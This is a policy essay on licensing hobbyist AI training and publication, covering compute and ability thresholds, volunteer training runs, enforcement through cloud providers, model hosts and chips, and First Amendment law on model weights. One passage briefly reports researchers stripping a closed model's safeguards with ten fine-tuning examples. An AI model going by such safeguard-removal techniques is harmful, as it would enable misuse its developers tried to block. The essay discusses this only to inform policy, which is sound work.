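Bommasani and colleagues note that duties during development are difficult to impose because nobody can test a model's abilities until training ends. An authority couldn't use the finished model's abilities to decide who may start training. If it required a licence to possess a capable model, a hobbyist could accidentally break the law by letting a training run finish.

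An ability tier could more sensibly determine what the developer may do next, such as publish the weights. Anthropic uses ability tiers for its own models. For chemical and biological weapons, the lower threshold covers help with known kinds of weapon and the higher one covers help with new kinds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

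These thresholds are descriptions, not scores, so Anthropic's specialists have to judge whether the evidence meets them. A hobbyist has no such team and would benefit from deciding that the model was safe. Bommasani and colleagues warn that few people may comply with a rule if they can decide for themselves whether it covers them, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

### Rules for particular subjects

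Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A licensing authority could go further and require a licence for any such model, whatever its size. Developers usually know what data they will train on, so they could apply before they start. Most hobbyists never use this kind of data and would be unaffected. Tripoli's rules for home-made rocket motors similarly limit which propellants members may use, whatever their level.

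It is hard to decide where a dangerous subject begins. Nobel and colleagues mention two beneficial systems: AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and speeds up drug discovery, and Wildbook, which recognises individual animals in photographs to help conservationists track endangered species. A rule about biological sequences would cover AlphaFold but not Wildbook, while a rule about biological data in general could cover both. The authority could limit the rule to data on dangerous pathogens, but it would then need experts to keep the list of pathogens up to date.

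A rule about sequence data would also miss general models, such as the ordinary chatbots that participants in the laboratory trial used. A subject tier for cyberattacks would exclude few models, because general models train on large amounts of code.

Inspectors would struggle to check what a developer had used, so the rule would depend heavily on honest declarations. Inspectors can't simply identify the training data from a model's weights, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way when a model has learned from another model's output.

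### From private use to a public service

A scheme based on release would let people train what they like at home and require more of them as more people gain access to the model. It could have four tiers: private use, sharing with a few people, publishing the weights and running a public service. Beginners could learn without a licence, and the authority could concentrate on models that strangers might use. The scheme would resemble the early restrictions on new drivers.

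Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release for advanced open-weight models, with developers releasing a model more openly only after showing that it is safe to do so. They criticize the lack of a common standard, which lets one company freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Their proposal isn't aimed at every hobbyist. They argue that the same rules shouldn't apply to models that differ as much as the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some of which were about 400 times as large as others.

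The authority might need separate permissions for publishing a model's weights and running it as a public service, instead of ranking one above the other, because which is more dangerous depends on the model. Nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them, whereas the operator of a service can watch for misuse and shut the service down. But people can use a service without a graphics card or technical skill. If a model undresses people in photographs, an easy website may do more damage than a file that few people know how to run, while the file is probably worse if the model helps with biological weapons.

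The rule would also need to define "a few people" as a number. Even with a limit of 20, someone in the group could pass the model on. A developer could also keep the weights private but publish the training data and instructions, and anyone with a few dollars could then make nearly the same adapter. Nobel and colleagues argue that openness is a matter of degree for each part of an AI system, and a rule about weights alone would not cover the published data and instructions.

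Tiers could also be based on the number of users. Few models on Hugging Face attract many downloads, so a threshold of 10,000 would spare nearly every hobbyist. But by the time a model reached the threshold, thousands of people might already have it. Developers of open-weight models also often can't count their users, because copies spread beyond the original page.

### The largest volunteer run

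Groups can train a model together over the internet. In one method, each participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different text for a while. Participants then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, which the software averages so that everyone continues from the same version. In another method, each computer holds only a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next computer.

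*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls the largest decentralized training run so far. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At least 70 participants contributed, with about 17 in an average round. The record is slightly uncertain, because Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest earlier runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a later run that trained a 100-billion-parameter model but stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, or about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

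Participants in Covenant-72B received rewards through a blockchain system, so they weren't volunteers in the ordinary sense. The organisers expected each to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which Cruz estimates cost about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day.

Pluralis-8B is closer to what hobbyists could do. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributing computers, most with consumer graphics cards, trained the model over 40 days. It has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, so the run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the same speed, the group would have needed about five months to reach 10²³ FLOP.

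An open project called Marin trained a model with about five times as much computing as Covenant-72B, but the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang donated that computing (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

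Volunteer runs could become much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in internet-based training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, although ordinary home computers couldn't train a model over the internet efficiently enough to reach that figure.

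Licensing every participant would make little sense. In the Pluralis run, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and none of them held the whole model. Someone who lends a graphics card doesn't choose the training data and can't test the result. The organiser makes those decisions, so licensing the organiser would be more useful.

### Five projects under four rules

Suppose an authority could choose one of four rules. A compute rule would require a licence to train with more than 10²³ FLOP, counting only the developer's own training. An ability rule would cover models that give substantial help with known biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A subject rule would cover training on biological sequences, and a release rule would cover publishing weights or running a public service.

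| Project | Compute rule | Ability rule | Subject rule | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student's small model | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence only if published |
| A private fine-tune of an open-weight model | No licence | Depends mostly on the base model | No licence | No licence |
| The same fine-tune, published | No licence | Same as when private | No licence | Licence |
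| A fine-tune of a biology model | No licence | Depends on test results | Licence, if it uses sequence data | Licence only if published |
| A volunteer run above 10²³ FLOP | Licence | Probably no licence yet | No licence | Licence if published |

The student falls outside the compute rule only because the threshold is so high. Publishing the private fine-tune changes who can use it but not what it can do, so only the release rule treats the private and published versions differently.

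The volunteer group falls under the compute rule even though its model, Covenant-72B, may be fairly weak. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, scored 65.6 percent.

| Rule | Whom it covers needlessly | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Volunteer groups that train fairly weak models | Nearly everyone who fine-tunes, including people who intend harm |
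| Ability | People who adapt a capable base model for a harmless purpose | Developers whose models nobody tests; makers of weak models that cause other harm, such as sexual deepfakes |
| Subject | Students and researchers who study harmless organisms | People who use general models for dangerous biology; people who build models for cyberattacks or deepfakes |
| Release | Students who post coursework; developers whose models hardly anyone downloads | People who misuse a model they never share |

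A mixture would probably work better than any of these alone. Private training could require no licence, and publishing an ordinary model might require only registration. The authority could require licences only from people who publish derivatives of the most capable base models or work with dangerous biological data, and from organisers of very large volunteer training runs. This would spare the student and most people who fine-tune models for themselves. It would still miss someone who downloads a capable model, adapts it for a crime and shares it with nobody. The ability rule covers that person, but it can be enforced only if someone else knows that the model exists.

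## Could a licence for training at home be enforced?

Someone who fine-tunes a model at home gives outsiders almost nothing to notice, whereas agents can trace a radio signal to its antenna and a large rocket needs an open field. A graphics card that draws 500 watts for 13 hours uses 6.5 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a small electric heater uses in four hours. Once the base model is on the computer, the work doesn't need an internet connection. The result is a file that fits on a memory stick and that anyone can copy.

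An authority would therefore have to rely mostly on the companies that hobbyists deal with before and after training. A seller, host or service that many people have to use is a chokepoint, and a rule imposed there reaches everyone who uses it.

### The argument that nobody could enforce it

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against enforcement in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They wrote it when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, in response to proposals to let only licensed companies build such models. They argue that malicious people can train without a licence. Governments could make data centres report heavy users, but training keeps getting cheaper, so the surveillance would have to cover more and more people. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between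 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Their main example was Falcon, a leading open model of the time, which took 384 processors 60 days to train, or about 553,000 processor-hours. They put the cost below $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, that much processor time would cost between $800,000 and $2.3 million. They accept that a licence for only the most powerful models might be more practical, but think it would need extraordinary government powers and gain a few years at most.

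Kapoor and Narayanan expected that more people would one day be able to afford to train models than governments could police. This argument is stronger against a licence for hobbyists, because fine-tuning can cost a few dollars and that many people can already afford it.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) answers a similar objection to banning dangerous models by noting that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though criminals ignore the bans. MacCarthy adds that most people would get a banned model from a site like Hugging Face or run it on rented servers, and that American law can be enforced against the companies that provide both.

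How much partial enforcement helps depends on who evades it. Suppose 100 people want to use a model for a serious attack and each has a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If a rule stops 90 of them at random, the chance falls to about 10 percent. But the people who get around the rule are likely to be the most capable. If the remaining ten each have a 5 percent chance instead, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 40 percent. Enforcement through companies is more promising against harms that many casual users cause, such as sexual deepfakes, because stopping most of those users prevents most of the harm.

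### Shops and chip makers

Everyone who trains models at home needs a graphics card or a suitable computer, so in principle a licence could be enforced where these are sold. A shop can see who bought what, but not how they will use it, and most buyers want to play games or edit video. If one buyer in 100 trains models, a licence check at the till would inconvenience 99 other people for every developer it found. It would also miss second-hand sales and hardware people already own.

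American chip rules target foreign buyers. In May, the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when those companies operate elsewhere (BIS, 2026). Commerce had also drafted a rule requiring American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An American who buys a gaming card in the United States needs no permission under these rules.

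Chip makers can put pressure on large customers because those customers want to buy again. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Nvidia cannot put the same pressure on someone who buys one card from a shop.

Smugglers evade even the controls on expensive data-centre chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors in about eight months before the US Justice Department broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 processors. A hobbyist needs only one much cheaper card to train an adapter.

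### Identity checks for rented computers

Hobbyists can rent processors when a job is too big for their own graphics card. No reliable figure exists for how many do. The share is probably high among people who train from scratch and lower among those who make adapters.

A rental company knows the customer's account and payment details, the number of processors and the hours of use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that companies use such records to work out each customer's total compute and report it to the government twice a year:

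compute = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of processors

For the three-hour nanochat run on eight H100 processors, assuming 40 percent of peak speed, this gives

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10,800 × 8 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A student's language model, a protein simulation and a model fine-tuned to write phishing emails could all use the same amount of compute, so the total doesn't reveal the purpose. Reading customers' files would reveal more, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) casts doubt on whether companies could legally and profitably monitor content on the scale required.

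In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule requiring identity checks by companies that rent out raw computing power. The companies would have collected identifying information from new customers, verified the identity of foreign ones, and reported any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. American hobbyists would have had to show little beyond their nationality.

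Commerce expected each check to take an employee about 20 minutes. It put the total annualised cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, because it didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. That averages about $11,000 per firm at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. Four large companies dominate the market, but nearly all of the possible resellers have 500 employees or fewer.

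If labour costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $20. The table compares this with the cost of renting processors for several jobs. The rate for the first job is nanochat's, about $3 per processor-hour.

| Rented job | Rental cost | A $20 check as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | About $10 | 200 percent |
| nanochat | About $72 | 28 percent |
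| Vergnes's 3.8-billion-parameter model | $998 | 2 percent |
| A run of 10²³ FLOP | At least $36,000 | Less than 0.1 percent |

A company would check each customer once, so regular customers would hardly notice the cost. For someone who wants to try a single fine-tune, the check could cost more than the computing. An exemption for small jobs would solve this, but it would also exempt most hobbyists.

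The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) also objected, arguing that good cybersecurity practices would work better than identity checks. Critics cited in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considered the checks incompatible with privacy rules. The Commerce Department apparently never finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, President Trump had rescinded one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

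Other proposals differ in how much companies would record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a fairly light version, proposed by the researchers Egan and Heim, in which companies count processor-hours and give a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a threshold. They never look at the customer's data or code. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have companies log all use under a verified identity and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified.

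Customers could still divide their work among several companies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that companies share information to prevent this, but rival firms would then have a record of what each customer had rented elsewhere.

A rule can also fail badly if it depends on facts about customers that a company doesn't have. The export order of June 2026 barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access to two models without a licence. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A rental company told to serve only licensed developers would need a register it could check instantly.

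### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States now restricts some rented computing, though not for hobbyists. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally use chips in other countries even when shipping those chips to China required a licence.

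A rule that took effect on 19 November narrows this gap by putting the duty on chip suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

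"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together. A hobbyist who rents eight H100s uses about 1 percent of that amount, and the rule also covers only supply to companies.

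Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the curbs exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The cost may still be large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled by 5 December. Some of the delayed business may return once companies get licences.

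The rule is enforceable partly because it covers a limited number of data centres, each with hundreds of expensive chips. The government can threaten to cut off their supply of chips. To police hobbyists the same way, it would have to lower the threshold by a factor of about 100 and cover private individuals in its own country.

### Sites that host models

A company that hosts model weights sees more hobby work than any other single company. Most hobbyists start by downloading a base model, often from Hugging Face, and those who share their results usually upload them to the same site. The host can see the file, its description, the account that uploaded it and the number of downloads. It can't see private training, and a downloader may not have an account.

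The cheapest rule would require developers to enter a licence number before publishing a model. If the authority kept an online register, the hosting site could check the number automatically, as a rocket dealer checks a buyer's certificate before selling a motor. Reviewing the thousands of new models that arrive each day would cost much more.

A check on downloads would cover more people, including those who never publish anything. The European Commission already lets open-source developers verify users' identities before a download. But each person who downloads a model can pass it on, so a check would work best for a new model that few people have, and would do almost nothing about a popular one with millions of downloads.

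No American law makes hosts check developers' credentials, and the federal government has in one respect loosened its controls on AI models. The November rule formally abolished an export category for certain AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. Gomes suggests making platforms liable for hosting models that run without verified safeguards. A liable site would probably delete doubtful models, including harmless ones, and a legal duty to remove such models would raise free-speech objections.

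A licence to publish is much easier to enforce than a licence to train, because publishing happens on a few large sites and a developer who wants other people to find a model has to put it somewhere visible.

### Fine-tuning services and payment companies

Companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload can see the most, because they have the base model, the training data and the finished model on their own computers. They could reject dangerous data or test whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests. Testing it on 1,000 questions would take less than 1 percent of the compute used in the fine-tuning example above.

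Such tests could catch changes that are too small for the European rules on modified models to cover. Gomes cites one such change, in which researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. But the tests can check only for known problems, and customers would have to let the company inspect data that may be private. People who want to avoid inspection can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own graphics card, as many hobbyists already do, so these services probably handle a small share of hobby work.

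Banks and card companies see the rental firm's name, the amount and the date, but not whether the customer trained a model or rendered an animation. They process most rental payments, but see nothing of what people do on computers they already own. The proposals for cloud identity checks borrow the idea from banking, where such checks help to catch money launderers, but they put the duty on the cloud company. That makes sense, since a bank could enforce a licence only by blocking payments to unlicensed rental firms, which would also cut off those firms' other customers.

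### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy reports that Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against this. They seem to have won more than they asked for, because the government's pre-release review apparently excludes all open-weight models, including American ones. MacCarthy thinks a general ban would be a terrible idea but wants the government to test these models and ban any that fail.

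The main objection, from AI reporter Tony Peng, is that people around the world copy published weights within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the models anyway. MacCarthy replies that a ban would drive the models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. He thinks the real limit is that American law can't easily reach hosts and customers in other countries. He therefore wants cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, and would require safety tests before any model is sold in the United States.

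Peng and MacCarthy largely agree that a ban on business use would stop law-abiding users but not determined ones. That could be enough if the government wants to punish Chinese developers for distillation, because losing American business customers would hurt them. It would do little to stop attackers, who don't worry about passing an audit.

Companies' own bans give some idea of how well even business users would comply. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes mere suspicions, and employees would take a federal law more seriously than an office policy, but it suggests that some staff would ignore a ban.

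A ban on hosting would raise the question of whether it covered derivatives, such as the many merged, quantized and adapted versions of Qwen. Hugging Face can easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but any change to the weights makes a match less certain. Hobbyists would lose legal access to some of their best base models, and the government would have to decide whether people who already had copies could keep using them.

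Gomes warns that restrictions push people towards foreign services and private computers, where nobody can see what they do. Most of his evidence concerns smuggled chips and office workers, so it doesn't show how many people would move if models were banned. The risk is still plausible for hobbyists, because free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already make it easy to run a model at home.

### Monitoring or capping private chips

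To control training on a home computer without searching the house, an authority would need to rely on the chip itself. Gomes outlines a possible scheme in which the manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a record of its work, a process called attestation. An authority can verify the record, and a chip that can't produce a valid record runs only a limited amount of AI work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly proposes that chips automatically report large-scale use to an authority.

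These proposals mainly concern data centres, where jobs are large and there are few owners. Home use is harder to cap because fine-tuning a model can take little compute. A cap low enough to prevent someone from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would also stop them from generating 300 million tokens with it. Someone running a busy software agent could generate that many without training anything.

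An authority could try to distinguish training from other computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that classifies jobs by their pattern of computing, and notes that large training runs draw high power steadily for a long time. An overnight video export on a home computer might draw power in much the same way.

The scheme would greatly reduce privacy. Its records would show when people used their computers, for how long and perhaps for what kind of task. Tying each chip to a licence would also require a register of owners, most of whom would never train a model. An error could disable someone's computer, and a hacker who gained control of the system might disable many at once. Gomes treats old hardware, large-scale verification and civil liberties as problems that still need solving. Cards sold before the scheme began would have no key, so the people most determined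 to avoid it could keep using those cards for years.

Ansari found that 15 of 20 proposed ways to monitor or control models in use rely on technology that companies already sell or run. But this finding applies to commercial services, and Ansari treats home computers as a gap in coverage.

A limit on how many data-centre processors a private person could own would be less intrusive. It would need only sales records and would affect very few hobbyists. But it wouldn't stop anyone from fine-tuning on a single card, and it wouldn't cover volunteer runs like Pluralis-8B, which relied mostly on consumer graphics cards.

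## Would a licence to train or publish a model be constitutional in the United States?

Publishing a model is the easiest act to police, but it also has the best claim to constitutional protection. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No American court has decided whether the government can require a licence to train a model or publish its weights. A carefully drafted licensing requirement for publishing the most dangerous models would probably survive a challenge, but one that covered everybody who fine-tunes a model at home would be much harder to defend.

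### Permission beforehand and punishment afterwards

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that blocks communication in advance. American courts distrust this more than punishment afterwards. If a state prosecutes someone over an article, readers have already seen it, and the prosecutor has to prove that it broke a particular law. An official who issues permits can stop the same article by refusing one or by never acting on the application. Officials also have good reason to refuse when in doubt, because the public will blame them for approving something harmful but won't miss an article it never saw.

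In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter with similar information. A ban on publishing a model's weights could likewise become pointless once a few people had copies.

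A licensing scheme is milder than a ban, and courts have accepted some, such as permits for parades. How strictly they review a scheme depends partly on what it covers. If it singles out speech by topic or opinion, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If the rule applies regardless of the message, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that doesn't restrict much more speech than that interest requires.

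Licence tiers based on a compute threshold are fairly safe legally because they don't depend on what a model can say, but they are a poor guide to which hobbyists' models are dangerous. A special tier for biology models matches the danger better, but a judge who considered models to be speech might see it as regulating speech by topic.

### Training, publishing and running a service

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, points out that a government could issue separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. For a hobbyist, the useful distinction is between training a model in private, publishing its weights and offering it as a service.

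The First Amendment limits rules on making speech as well as on communicating it, so it could cover someone who trains a model in private. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI firms make protected editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's aims. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expression. Barthold writes about companies, but a hobbyist who picks 500 poems for a fine-tune makes the same sort of choice.

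A service raises a different question, because its users receive text that no person wrote. Barthold thinks the First Amendment protects this text because people have a right to receive ideas from any source. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept the post office from delivering communist propaganda from abroad unless the recipient asked for it. The law professor Peter Salib replies that a chatbot's answer is neither its developer's speech nor its user's, since both may disagree with it. He considers the chatbot a tool that helps people speak, like a loudspeaker, and the government has more freedom to regulate such tools than speech itself.

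On either view, the government couldn't refuse a licence because a chatbot criticised the president. But it might be able to require a licence for a service because of what the service does. In 2000 a federal appeals court let a regulator require registration from the seller of a program that signalled when to trade currency futures. The seller had advised customers to follow the signals without using their own judgement, so the court treated the program more like a machine than like advice.

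### The source-code cases

Most of the law on publishing software comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when posting a strong encryption program online could require an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share the paper describing it or its source code, the text that programmers write and read.

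Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel also objected to the licensing process, which gave officials wide discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and left applicants unable to challenge that decision in court. It did not decide whether the First Amendment covers object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs.

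Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains why this victory settled less than many programmers believe. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein post his work before they could rule. The opinion has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

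Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The government let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a licence for an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the licence was lawful. It also said that judges should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

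A year later, another appeals court agreed that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it. Together, these cases establish that code can be speech, but not that all code is speech or that the government can't restrict code that is. Rozenshtein quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who objected to *Junger* on the grounds that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but doesn't make the padlock speech.

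A recent case about printable guns is closer to a hobbyist licence, because New Jersey makes it a crime to send files for printing a gun to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company that published the files lost because it hadn't explained what they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add details. The trial court never reached the question of prior restraint.

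Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to resolve a conflict between this ruling and *Junger*. The Sixth Circuit first asks whether code communicates something and considers its function later, while the Third Circuit requires evidence of expression before the First Amendment applies at all. In Third Circuit states such as Pennsylvania and New Jersey, a hobbyist without a lawyer might therefore have to explain what a file of numbers expresses before a judge would consider whether the licence was reasonable.

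### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are generally not speech. People use weights to make a computer do something, rather than to explain ideas to each other as they do with source code. Even an expert can't tell what billions of parameters mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats distributing weights as conduct.

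On this reasoning, a training program has a better claim to protection than the model it produces, because hobbyists write, read and discuss training scripts, as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Courts might therefore uphold a licence requirement for publishing weights but strike down one for publishing the script. That would leave a large gap in the scheme, since people can often use a script and its data to train a similar model themselves.

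In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that a language model's weights have a stronger claim to protection as speech than an algorithm does. He describes an algorithm as a set of instructions, and courts have let governments punish people for distributing instructions on making drugs or evading taxes. He says weights encode a collection of human speech that somebody selected, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. He compares weights to a digital photograph, which is also an unreadable list of numbers until software decodes it. He limits the argument to language models and would treat a model of protein folding like other scientific data.

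The photograph is a weak comparison because decoding it recovers a picture that someone took, while a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote. The point about selection is stronger and may help hobbyists more than companies. A person who fine-tunes a model on their late grandfather's letters has made a more personal choice than a company that collects much of the web. Someone who only quantizes a model has made almost no choice about its content. A court could reasonably treat the fine-tuned model and the quantized one differently, but a licensing office that handles thousands of uploads a day could hardly examine each one for signs of expression.

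Rozenshtein also allows exceptions. A ban on distributing weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He thinks this exception is unlikely to matter much because most people use models in the cloud, but it matters more to hobbyists who run models at home. Distributing a model might also express a message. For example, if someone published an abliterated model to protest against AI regulation, the First Amendment would apply, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

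In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Salib and Doni Bloomfield argue that a rule against releasing models that could help cause mass casualties is about what the weights do, so it should face intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But they think a state would go too far if it rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

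Strict scrutiny wouldn't necessarily defeat a licence. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was near. But that ban covered people who worked with listed groups and left them free to speak independently, whereas a hobbyist who publishes a model for everyone is acting independently.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

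In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and advises lawmakers to build First Amendment protections into any licence regardless. This is sensible, because the protections would make the scheme fairer even if courts later decided that weights weren't speech.

The main list of safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a theatre owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that censors must decide within a short, fixed time, that a court must review any ban promptly, and that the censors must prove their case. Other rulings require definite standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike.

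The Court relaxed these requirements in 2002 for permits that don't depend on the message. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, had up to 28 days to decide, and could refuse only for one of 13 listed reasons. The city didn't have to go to court to justify each refusal, but it still needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal before a judge.

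A compute-based licence would resemble Chicago's permit, but one that depends on the content of a model's output is closer to film censorship, so a cautious legislature would include all of the *Freedman* safeguards.

| Safeguard | Licence based on training compute | Licence based on a model's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Definite standards | Easy to state as a number | Hard; "substantial help" with a weapon leaves a lot to the examiner |
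| Short deadline | Software could approve most applications at once | Difficult; careful tests can take weeks |
| Prompt review by a judge | Mostly a dispute about arithmetic | Needs expert witnesses and perhaps secret test questions |
| Government must prove its case | Probably not required | Possibly required, and hard to do for a small model |

An exam for developers could meet the first requirement if the authority published the syllabus and pass mark, as the FCC does for radio, but a condition that applicants be "responsible" could not. The current federal review of advanced models would also do badly on this requirement, since even which models it covers is unclear (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

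The deadline would cause the most trouble in practice. If every new model on Hugging Face needed approval and the authority had 14 days for each, it would have about 35,000 applications pending at any time. Applications would have to be approved automatically if the authority missed the deadline, or the backlog would amount to a ban. Court review would also have to be much faster than in the rocket clubs' case against ATF, which took nine years.

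Even a licence tier that requires no test could be unconstitutional. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule that people needed a permit to go door to door promoting a cause, although the permit was free and anyone who filled in the form received one. The Court objected that the rule covered far more speech than the village needed to prevent fraud and crime, and that it took away people's anonymity. Registering everyone who uploads a model could raise the same objections, while registering only people who publish derivatives of the most capable base models would be easier to justify. A duty to report how a model works might also be unconstitutional. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI firms to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test.

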